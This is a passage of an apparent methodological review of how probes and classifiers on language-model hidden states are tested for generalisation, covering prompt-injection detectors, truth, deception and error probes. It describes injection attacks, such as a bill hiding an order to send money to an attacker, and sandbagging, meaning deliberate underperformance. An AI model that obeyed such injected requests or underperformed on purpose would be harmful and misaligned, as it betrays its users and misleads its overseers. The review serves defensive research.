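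This is strong evidence that the classifiers use form, because most of their alarms remained after the harmful content was removed. It is less clear which aspect of form matters, because GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding replacements, which can produce odd sentences, and its rewording changes a prompt's general style as well as its grammar. The training data also did nothing to discourage reliance on form, since no benign prompt was matched in form to a malicious one.

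The classifiers also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%. They take this as a sign that the hidden-state classifiers also rely on surface patterns. I find this unconvincing by itself and much weaker evidence than the harmless copies, because harmful requests do contain different words from harmless ones, and two classifiers can get similar scores for different reasons.

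When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Some of these prompts may have been in the models' training data, since AdvBench and HarmBench are well known. Even so, the result suggests that the classifiers' failures don't come from the models' inability to recognise harm.

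Fine-tuning the whole language model doesn't remove the problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on labelled examples to reject attacks. Their refusal rate for a harmless task rose from below 10% to as much as 90% when the task came late in the prompt. Inserting one string that is common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. These are the worst cases, so typical effects may be much smaller.

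The training data could plausibly explain all three effects. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* explains that the attacks in many of these datasets come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics. Fomin's version of BIPIA has the first pattern, since it puts every injected instruction at the end of the email, code or table.

### Search queries that lead to scams

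Paudel and Stringhini applied leave-one-category-out testing to LOKI, a system that helps investigators choose search queries that will return many scam websites. LOKI gives each query a toxicity score, which estimates the share of the returned websites that are scams. An automatic scam detector supplies the true shares for training and testing.

During training, a "teacher" model reads both the query and descriptions of the search results. A "student" model then learns to imitate the teacher from the query alone, so it can score queries that nobody has searched yet. For each of five categories, Paudel and Stringhini trained the system without that category and measured the share of scams returned by the queries it ranked highest:

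| Held-out category | Best simple rule | Model trained on queries only | LOKI's student | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency and money | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Adult services and gambling | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Medicine and pharmacy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pets and animals | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

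These are shares of websites, not AUROCs, so 0.5 doesn't represent chance performance. The last column shows the maximum possible share, obtained by picking the queries with the highest true shares. LOKI's student reached 63% to 87% of that maximum. For shopping, its queries returned about 50 scam sites each, compared with 41 for the best simple rule and a maximum of 66.

The simple rules select queries by features such as low competition among advertisers or words about price. The best rule in each row is the one that did best on that category, which gives the rules an unfair advantage. The student still beat the best rule in four categories and equalled it in the fifth, so it must have learned something that carries over to new kinds of scam.

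Lists of telltale phrases transferred less well between categories. Phrases taken from medical queries detected medical queries with an average share of 0.23. The share was 0.18 for phrases from shopping, such as "cheap" and "sale", and 0.14 for those from adult services and gambling.

LOKI's scores may be slightly too high because Paudel and Stringhini used a tenth of the held-out category's data to choose the best version of the teacher. A strict test would not use any of that data to make the choice. They also don't report how well LOKI does on a category it was trained on, so readers can't tell from the table how much accuracy it loses on a new one.

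They attribute the weak result for shopping to the difficulty of passing on the teacher's knowledge when the test data differ from the training data. The student fell short of the teacher there (0.12 against 0.15). But every held-out category was new to the student, and it matched the teacher on medicine and slightly beat it on cryptocurrency. The model trained on queries alone also did worst on shopping, the only category where it lost to a simple rule. Shopping queries may therefore be inherently harder to judge for a model trained on other kinds of scam.

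## Probes for truth, deception and error tested on unseen categories

Some probes are meant to detect a property that doesn't depend on subject matter, such as whether a statement is true, whether a model is deceiving someone or whether a calculation contains a mistake. A probe that has learned such a property should work on subjects missing from its training data. Holding out categories tests this, but passing is weak evidence if the held-out examples still resemble the training examples in other ways.

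### History: new topics, then negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran an early test of this kind. They collected true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made true statements by putting facts from a table into simple sentences, and false ones by substituting another item's entry.

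In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They held out each topic in turn and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy averaged 71% with one language model and 83% with another, where guessing would give about 50%.

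Each test used a new topic but usually kept the same sentence form. Most statements affirm something about a named thing, such as which country a city is in. A classifier could score well on them by checking whether the two names go together.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, changed the form. They tested probes trained on affirmative statements on negated ones, and the probes failed to generalise. The following sentences show how that can happen:

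| Statement | Do the names go together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon is in Peru | No | No |
| Lyon is not in France | Yes | No |
| Lyon is not in Peru | No | Yes |

A classifier that labels a statement true whenever the names in it are associated, as a city is with its country, gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Training on affirmative statements about cities and testing on affirmative statements about companies wouldn't expose this flaw, because a company is associated with its home country in the same way.

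Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that the training data could explain such failures. They built pairs of opposing datasets, such as statements about which country a city is in and their negations, or "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. If half the training statements are negated, a probe that only checks whether the city and country match is right half the time, which is no better than chance. They found that training on such pairs generally helped probes generalise to other datasets, including ones with a different sentence structure.

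For a linear probe, success on all four kinds of statement is also stronger evidence about the language model. Let $a$ be 1 if the names go together and −1 if they don't, and let $n$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true when $an = 1$. A linear probe with access only to these two features computes

$$s = w_1 a + w_2 n + b$$

The scores of the two true kinds add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two false kinds, so no threshold can have both true kinds above it and both false kinds below it. If a linear probe classifies all four kinds correctly, the hidden state must contain something more, such as a feature that already combines $a$ and $n$. A neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's could combine $a$ and $n$ itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the language model had combined them.

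A new topic in an old sentence form is therefore a weaker test than a new form. In the bank notes, a probe might learn that "denied" in the evidence slot means fraud. It could then pass a test on a new fraud type whose notes use the same word, but fail on "The supplier did not deny changing its account", which points to an innocent payment. A designer can separate the effects of topic and form by testing on new topics in old forms, old topics in new forms, and new topics in new forms.

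### Planted errors of an unseen type

Goel and colleagues paired correct and corrupted solutions in their arithmetic data too. The wrong results come in five types. In addition to their main evaluation, they held out one type at a time:

| Held-out error type | How the result goes wrong | Lowest AUROC of any model | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 48 becomes 49 | 0.916 | 0.992 |
| Wrong operation | 6 × 8 becomes 6 + 8 | 0.930 | 1.00 |
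| Wrong unit | Minutes become hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | 48 becomes 480 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage base | 30% becomes 70% | 0.987 | 1.00 |

Each model's average was between 0.968 and 0.996. Two of the five models are the same Qwen model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Their scores are identical for every error type, so the results amount to four separate tests.

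Each test used a new type of error but kept the same problem templates, solution layout and correct solutions for comparison. Goel and colleagues consider the off-by-one result the strongest evidence that the probe represents error in general. That seems right, because 49 looks much like 48, whereas a result ten times too large may stand out without any calculation.

But another of their results suggests that surface cues could explain much of the performance. They trained some probes on the hidden state of the last token and others on the average over all tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B, the averaged version already reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, the embedding layer, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is. A probe on that average can detect roughly which words and digits occur and how often, but it can't compare a result with the calculation that produced it.

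Goel and colleagues attribute the 0.91 score to averaging, which includes tokens that come after the model has processed the error. But a layer-0 probe can use only the identity of those tokens. Goel and colleagues also conclude that the signal comes from computation, because the last-token probe scored exactly 0.500 at layer 0. That probe would also score 0.500 if every prompt ended with the same token.

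One possible cue is an unusual number. The templates draw their inputs from fixed lists, so correct results may tend to be round or fall within a familiar range. Adding one or multiplying by ten could then give a result that rarely occurs in correct solutions. A probe that recognised unusual numbers would also do well on an error type it had never seen. Goel and colleagues don't report testing the layer-0 probe on each held-out type, which would help show how far such cues carry over.

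Goel and colleagues pooled the correct solutions across the five rounds and changed only which errors the probe trained on, so the test may include correct solutions from the training set. The probe may have memorised those solutions as correct, which would raise the AUROC. It may also have learned to associate a problem with the "correct" label and then been tested on an incorrect solution to the same problem, which would lower the AUROC.

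The study also compared random folds with folds that kept all versions of a problem together. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.003. According to the study, grouping the versions removes leakage from shared templates, but the folds are grouped by problem, not by template function. With 500 problems and 12 functions, each function produces about 42 problems, and all 12 almost certainly appear on both sides of every split. If the probe learned which results are normal for each template, this test wouldn't reveal it. Holding out whole template functions would be a better check.

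The 0.003 difference is smaller than others in the study. For example, the same layer and token choice in the smaller Llama model give an AUROC of 0.985 in the main results and 0.995 in the comparison of folds.

### Six politically sensitive topics

Training accuracy is even weaker evidence about a probe than accuracy on a random split. Frank (2026) shows this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, using 24 prompts on six topics that are politically sensitive in China and 24 controls, which are equivalent questions about other subjects. Frank trained linear probes to tell the two groups apart, and in all nine models they classified every training prompt correctly at every layer examined.

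He got the same 100% for prompts about food and technology. In Qwen3-8B, he also got 100% after shuffling the labels at random, at every layer examined from the third onward. Each hidden state in that model has 4,096 numbers and there are only 48 prompts, so a linear classifier can usually find weights that fit any labels. In cross-validation, shuffled labels gave about 50%.

Frank then tested the probes on each topic with that topic left out of training. At the best layer, mean accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. Each held-out topic had the same question format and kind of control as the training topics.

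The number of prompts in each fold is unclear. The study lists fold sizes that add up to 24, although it says that the dataset has 48 prompts. Some of the reported accuracies are also impossible with the listed sizes. For instance, Qwen3-8B scored 88% on Xinjiang, but a fold of four prompts can only give 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Doubling every fold fixes both problems:

| Held-out topic | Prompts listed | Prompts that fit the scores |
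|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 8 | 16 |
| Tibet | 4 | 8 |
| Xinjiang | 4 | 8 |
| Xi Jinping and the Communist Party | 4 | 8 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 4 |
| COVID | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 48 |

The 88% is then seven out of eight. Two models scored 94% on Tiananmen, which matches 15 out of 16, and another scored 81%, which matches 13 out of 16. The study mentions eight Tiananmen prompts in another experiment, which is consistent with the 16 being eight sensitive prompts and eight controls.

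Even with the larger sizes, the folds are tiny. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% would get all four COVID prompts right 41% of the time. Frank reports zero-width confidence intervals for the three models with perfect scores, but these intervals come from resampling the results. If every answer is correct, every resample will also have a perfect score, however small the fold.

Every topic counts equally in the mean, so one mistake on COVID lowers the mean by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a mistake on Tiananmen. GLM-Z1 scored 100% and the related GLM-4 scored 94.8%, so Frank suggests that training a model to reason sharpens its representation of political sensitivity. With the doubled folds, the gap between the two scores comes from four prompts.

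Some topics may be harder for the probe than others. In Qwen3-8B, it classified all the Tiananmen and COVID prompts correctly by the third layer. On Tibet it scored 62.5% at layers 6 to 9 and 87.5% by layer 12, which would be five and seven prompts out of eight. On Xinjiang it never got more than seven right. A difference of one or two prompts can't establish Frank's interpretation that the model represents some topics more distinctly.

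The choice of layer matters more for some models than others. Frank picked the best of about 12 layers after seeing the held-out scores. As a check, he averaged the scores over layers between 40% and 75% of each model's depth. For six of the eight models, this average was within six points of the best layer's score. But GLM-4's score fell from 94.8% at the best layer to 78.8% on average, and Phi-4-mini's fell from 99.0% to 83.3%.

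The probe may also have learned to detect China as a subject rather than political sensitivity. The sensitive prompts all concern China or its government and the controls concern other subjects, so a probe that detected only the subject would pass every round. Phi-4-mini, from the US company Microsoft, scored as high at its best layer as most of the Chinese models did at theirs. This would be expected if the probe mainly detected the subject, although a model can represent a subject as sensitive without censoring it. Testing the probe on harmless questions about China, such as its rivers, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

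Frank ranks a held-out score at only the second of four levels of evidence, below experiments that alter the hidden states. In four models, he removed the direction that separates the average sensitive prompt from the average control. Three then gave accurate factual answers, while the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events. This is evidence that the direction affects the models' answers on these topics, which a probe score can't show. But he calculated the direction from all six topics, so the experiment doesn't test whether one learned from five would work on the sixth.

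### Eight kinds of accident

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has the best-designed split among these studies. Yu, Kong and colleagues study how language models assign responsibility and blame in stories where someone causes harm. They use linear probes to detect five facts about a character: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

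In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. Only the platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning one of them, and the platoon leader chooses that one. The foresight label is therefore "yes" for the platoon leader and "no" for the general. Since one story can have different labels for different characters, a probe can't succeed just by recognising the story.

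Yu and colleagues made 472 of these stories in Chinese from 11 templates and translated them into English. The stories cover eight scenario types, such as traffic accidents, food allergies, laboratory accidents and military strikes. They held out whole scenario types to prevent probes from benefiting from familiar events or templates. They also kept the two languages apart so that a probe couldn't train on the translation of a test story.

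Each template belongs to a single scenario type, so the split also ensures that no template appears in both the training and test sets. For example, three templates produce stories about companies, and all three go into the test set together. The held-out stories have new events, new templates and often new character roles, but their general style and the questions about responsibility and blame stay the same.

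The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on "yes" and "no" examples, so 50% is chance. Probes for deliberate action and for duty scored close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. Foresight was harder to detect, particularly in the two smallest models. Averaged over all five models, five facts and every layer, the score was 73.8% at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and 71.1% just before it stated its judgement. The probes therefore don't depend on the model first spelling out the facts. These averages include early layers, where scores are usually lower, so a well-chosen layer would do better.

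These figures combine predictions for unseen scenario types with predictions for a second set of stories, which Yu and colleagues adapted from Reddit posts and split at random. This second set supplies 37.5% of the questions. An overall balanced accuracy of 71.1% would imply about 66% on the held-out scenario types if the probes scored 80% on the Reddit stories, and about 78% if they scored 60%. Yu and colleagues also give no random-split result for the templated stories, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the probes lose on a new type of accident.

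The result for duty needs extra caution. In every group of templates, a character's role determines whether they have a duty to prevent the harm, as a parent does towards a child or a supervisor towards an intern. The probe could therefore score well by detecting who is in charge. That is partly legitimate, because duties do come from roles, but it doesn't show that the probe would work for a supervisor who had no duty in a particular case. Foresight is a better test because it varies independently of role in all the groups, and the probes did worse on it. However, deliberate action also varies in most of the stories, and probes detected it well.

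For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on short sequences of characters from the story's text, without using a language model's hidden states. In the three larger models, the probes beat this classifier at most layers. However, the classifier's input included only the story and not the question, which names the person being asked about. It would have to give the same answer for the general and the platoon leader, and get one of them wrong. Adding the question to its input would make the comparison fairer.

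Yu and colleagues also shifted the models' hidden states along the directions their probes had learned, then checked whether the models assigned more or less blame, as theories of human judgement predict. For deliberate action and duty, the shifts had the predicted effect in all five models at 60% and 80% of their depth. Shifts of the same size in random directions, or in directions learned from shuffled labels, worked significantly less well. The probes' directions therefore influence the models' judgements, even if the probes partly rely on roles.

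### A fixed answer template and the choice of tokens

In all these studies, researchers must also choose which tokens' hidden states to give the probe. One person's small experiment, described in a forum post, suggests that this choice can reverse a template's apparent effect.

The experiment used data from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The author trained probes on 287 role-play responses, some honest and some deceptive, and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive test answers were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. The test set had a new type of deception and a new response layout, but the hidden states came from the same language model.

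The author also replaced each test answer with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option it had chosen. One probe used the average over all tokens in the response, and another used the average over the last four:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

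The fixed sentence raised the AUROC by 0.207 with the first probe and lowered it by 0.192 with the second. These changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The author chose the last four tokens after exploring other models, then settled the analysis before running it on Llama-3.2-3B, the model tested here. This makes it less likely that the finding comes from trying many options and keeping the most striking result.

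The fixed sentence did not necessarily make the first probe better at detecting deception. An AUROC of 0.221 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, and 0.428 is only closer to chance. The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that made an answer deceptive but keeps the answer's label, so most of the evidence of deception is gone. The two probes were trained on different tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of testing. It also doesn't show that layout caused the original failure, because a model may represent role-played deception and sandbagging differently.

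The test data contain a strong shortcut too. The questions come from two sources, and the source alone predicts whether an answer is deceptive with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite effects also appeared within each source, but one source had only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones.

The experiment held out only one model, so it can't show how common such reversals are. In an early test on a Gemma model, the fixed sentence hardly changed the score when the author averaged over the whole response. But the choice of tokens also made a large difference to Goel and colleagues' layer-0 probes, even when the category stayed the same.

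## Cues shared by every category, which holding one out cannot reveal

Leave-one-category-out testing can't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue that marks the positive examples in every category, as unusual numbers may do in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic data. Such a cue stays in the training data in every round and works just as well on the test set.

Suppose each category of bank notes has three templates for fraud and three for innocent payments, and the designer starts every fraud template with "Alert raised on" and a date. When invoice redirection is held out, the phrase appears in all 450 fraudulent training notes, all 150 fraudulent invoice notes, and none of the innocent notes in either set. A classifier that checks only for the phrase therefore gets an AUROC of 1 on invoice redirection. It also gets 1 when any of the other three categories is held out, on a random split, and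 on a template-disjoint split. A classifier that correctly uses the suppliers' and customers' replies would get the same scores.

The cue needn't be perfect. If it appears in a share $p$ of the fraudulent notes and a share $q$ of the innocent ones, a classifier that checks only for the cue gets

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and $q$ = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.90. If the designer had left the phrase out of the invoice templates, $p$ and $q$ would both be 0 in the round that holds out invoices, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Holding out a category can expose a cue only if the cue predicts the label differently in that category.

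Shared cues arise easily because one person or program often makes the positive examples for every category in the same way. Finding these cues requires tests other than holding out a category.

### Baselines that never use the evidence

A surface-only baseline is a classifier given only features that don't contain the evidence, such as length or position. If it scores well, a classifier can pass the test without the evidence.

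Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied one such baseline to 14 benchmarks. Their classifier uses six features of a text: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and the variety of vocabulary. For question-answering benchmarks it reads the answer but never the question. Its AUROC varied enormously:

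| Benchmark | Task | AUROC of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Tell correct answers from made-up ones | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The same for medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Tell true from false answers about common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| SNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | 0.591 |
| PIQA | Choose the answer that fits physical common sense | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so counting words is nearly enough to tell them apart. The benchmark HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and on those the six features reach 0.971. A hallucination detector that had only learned to flag long answers would therefore do well on most of HaluBench, even though HaluBench looks like an independent test.

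TruthfulQA's main cue is negation. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues point out that questions about misconceptions often call for a negative answer, so the cue may not come from careless writing. But a truth probe that relies on this cue has still learned to detect negation rather than truth.

To test whether classifiers learn these cues, they wrote 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. They trained linear classifiers on all of TruthfulQA, using representations from nine language and embedding models. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and in 63.4% of 131 pairs written without regard to the cues. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the cues, although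 pairs written to reverse them are an extreme test.

They also cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly deleting the pair that most reinforced the cues, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Classifiers trained on the smaller set did significantly better on the inverted pairs for five of the nine models. Llama's classifier still got only 45.0%, so some misleading signal remained. The six features have an AUROC of 0.528 on the cleaned set, but this isn't independent evidence that the cleaning worked, because the procedure deletes pairs until the AUROC falls to 0.53 or below.

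A low score from a surface-only baseline rules out only the features that the baseline uses. A classifier could often label SNLI, the Stanford inference dataset, from the second sentence alone, even though its baseline score of 0.591 looks fairly harmless.

A baseline's high score also doesn't show that the probe uses the same features. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a model that operates websites and tried to detect instructions that an attacker had hidden in the page's text or in a tool's output. A baseline using four numbers scored a perfect 1.000 on both kinds of attack, while the probe on hidden states scored 0.705 and 0.771, so the probe was clearly not using everything the baseline used. One of the four numbers is the difference in length between the prompt and the same prompt without the attack. It is zero for every clean example and positive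 for every attack, so the baseline is bound to succeed, but a detector in real use would not have that number.

For the bank notes, the surface-only baseline is most informative when it is run through the same four rounds as the probe. If word count and punctuation score 0.95 on a random split but 0.55 on held-out categories, those cues differ between categories, and holding one out controls for them. If they still score 0.90 on held-out categories, a probe's 0.93 in the same rounds is little evidence that it has learned to use the replies.

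### Queries worded to mislead

A stricter comparison gives the baseline the full text but limits it to simple features, such as word counts. Some of the words are legitimate evidence, so the baseline's score doesn't measure only shortcuts. It shows how much of the probe's score a baseline can match using vocabulary alone.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for probes that predict what a user's request will require of a language model. The probes make three yes-or-no predictions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. The result for a request counts as correct only if all three predictions are right. Guessing would achieve this 12.5% of the time on the balanced main test.

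| Test | Probes on four models | Three text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 920 queries | 92.5% to 94.8% | 83.3% to 86.0% |
| Misleading wording, 220 queries | 58.2% to 62.3% | 35.9% to 38.6% |

On the main test, the probes' lead over the best baseline is only 7 to 9 points. The test includes 400 queries from five subject areas that the researchers held out of the matching part of the training data. But GPT-5-mini wrote both those queries and half of the training set, so any phrase it tends to use for one kind of request could also appear in the queries on the new subjects.

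The second test uses queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One of them states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many the report lists. The title suggests looking up current inventory, but the answer is already in the query. On these queries the probes' lead over the baselines grows to 20 to 24 points, which is fairly strong evidence that the probes use information the baselines miss.

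However, the probes also lose 30 to 34 points compared with the main test. They may partly rely on the misleading words, or the queries may be harder. Testing equally intricate queries without the misleading words would help separate these explanations. The selection of queries might also favour the probes somewhat, since another language model first had to work out the labels and approve each query, while word counts played no part in the selection.

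Choo and colleagues removed one shortcut by design. In the part of the data that GPT-5-mini wrote, every scenario has one query for each of the eight combinations of answers, so the scenario's subject can't predict the label. The other half of the training data lacks this protection, and some combinations there come from a particular benchmark, which they acknowledge could introduce stylistic cues.

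### Control tasks

A control task replaces the real labels with random ones to see how much a probe can learn from the structure of the data alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity:

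| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score similarly on the real task, but the neural network's 97.3% is weaker evidence of what the language model represents, because the network can memorise almost any tag for a word.

Selectivity does not detect shared cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. In the bank notes, a probe that looks only for "Alert raised on" is 100% accurate on the real labels. If the control gives each note its own random label, a probe is about 50% accurate on new notes. The first probe's selectivity is then about 50 points, the highest possible in this case.

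One could instead give each template a random label, shared by all its notes. This would test whether a probe can recognise templates on a random split, but with 24 templates it almost certainly can. Fomin's classifier easily identified 18 source datasets from hidden states.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more useful control. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States early in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between a state and its label. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect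 more than position.

The same method works for templates. Suppose half of the bank templates open with "Alert raised on" and 80% of their notes are fraudulent, while the other half lack the phrase and 20% of their notes are fraudulent. After the labels are shuffled within each template, the replies no longer predict the label, but the phrase still does. By the formula above, a control probe that has learned the phrase gets an AUROC of 0.80 on a held-out category. A probe trained and tested on the real labels gets close to 1 if it has learned to use the replies. The gap between the two AUROCs is what the probe gains from differences between notes that share a template.

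If each template has a single label, shuffling labels within templates changes nothing, so the control gets the same score as the real probe and the data can't show whether the probe uses the replies. The method also misses cues inside the slots. Shuffling breaks the label's link to larger payments as well as its link to the replies, so a probe that relies on the amount would appear to use the replies.

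Comparing probes by selectivity has its own critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task hardly resembles language, since a word such as "love" would always get the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity ranked it worst of the probes compared, but the study's other evidence contradicted that ranking.

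### The same step without the attack

Matched negatives test a suspected cue directly. Each one shares a positive example's template, position or formatting but lacks the evidence. If the probe scores the two alike, it was responding to what they share.

Li and colleagues used this method on another form of attack, a malicious banner on a screenshot of a web page. Their probe told screenshots with the banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then kept the banner's place, font and colour and changed what was in it. The same probe, without retraining, scored as follows:

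| Content of the banner | Against clean screenshots | Malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe flagged gibberish as reliably as it flagged attacks. The 0.718 could reflect some sensitivity to content, but the study drew its harmless commands from a set of only five. The test set also has only 20 attacks, so the 95% interval around 0.489 is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647.

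Li and colleagues also trained a probe only on attacks hidden in text. It scored 0.512 on the banners, so it didn't generalize to a new kind of attack. The scrambled banners give a better idea of what a probe trained on banners had learned.

### Conversation statistics and clean twins

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) extends this work to six language models acting as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. The agent calls tools to carry out a user's task, and an attacker hides a request in something the agent will read, such as a file or an email. The probe reads the agent's hidden state at each step and should raise an alarm if the agent has just read an injected request.

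In the usual evaluation, the negatives are the other steps of the attacked conversations. These steps also differ from the positives in position and length, because injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool's output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built a surface-only baseline from seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, of the latest tool output, and of all tool outputs combined.

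| Usual evaluation | Seven statistics | Standard probes |
|---|---|---|
| Applications seen in training | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| New applications | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The second row shows the results of training on two of the four applications and testing on the others. This is a leave-one-category-out test with two categories held out at a time, and it barely lowered either score. AgentDojo places its attacks similarly in every application, so a new application has new tools, data and tasks but the same statistical traces of an attack.

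They then took each attack and changed only what the agent had just read. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill containing a formatted block, apparently signed by the user, with an order to send money to the attacker's account. The clean twin is the same step in a conversation with no injection. The harmless look-alike keeps the block and the signature but replaces the order with a note that a planning review has moved to Friday. Two further cases replace the block with a plain sentence. One contains the attacker's request, which the probe should flag, and the other contains a harmless instruction to a person, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.

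The seven statistics reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.75 against the clean twins and 0.59 to 0.65 against the look-alikes, so these comparisons remove most of what made the usual evaluation easy. The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against the twins in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injection itself. Their false alarm rate was still very high.

The remedy was to add matched negatives to the training data. For each formatted attack in the training set, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a harmless look-alike. They also added the rest of the clean conversations, and the attacker's request as plain text with a positive label, so that formatting alone would not indicate an attack. The table shows the median share of each case that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

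| Case | Familiar applications: standard | Familiar: matched negatives | New applications: standard | New: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications this is a large improvement, with almost no increase in missed attacks. The probes with matched negatives also use a different training method, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms, since probes trained with that method on the standard data still flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the look-alikes. All of these probes had an AUROC of about 1.00 on the usual evaluation, so it couldn't have shown which was better.

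Each kind of negative mostly fixes its own cue. In a separate comparison, adding only the twins lowered false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only the look-alikes lowered false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%. Adding the same number of harmless steps from other points in the clean conversations lowered false alarms on twins only to 45%, so the benefit of the twins comes largely from the matching, not just from more harmless data.

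Adding the matched negatives also improved a simple classifier that counts words in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the share of look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 4%.

### New applications and reused accounts

The results in new applications are harder to interpret. False alarms fell to 6% and 10%, lower even than in familiar applications, but the probes also missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. Kale and Vishwanath explain that their probes give lower scores overall in new applications. At the same threshold, lower scores lead to fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

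AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, improved much less. Against clean twins in new applications, the median rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for formatted attacks and from 0.78 to 0.85 for plain-text attacks. The matched negatives therefore improved the ranking, but much of the drop in false alarms probably comes from the lower scores.

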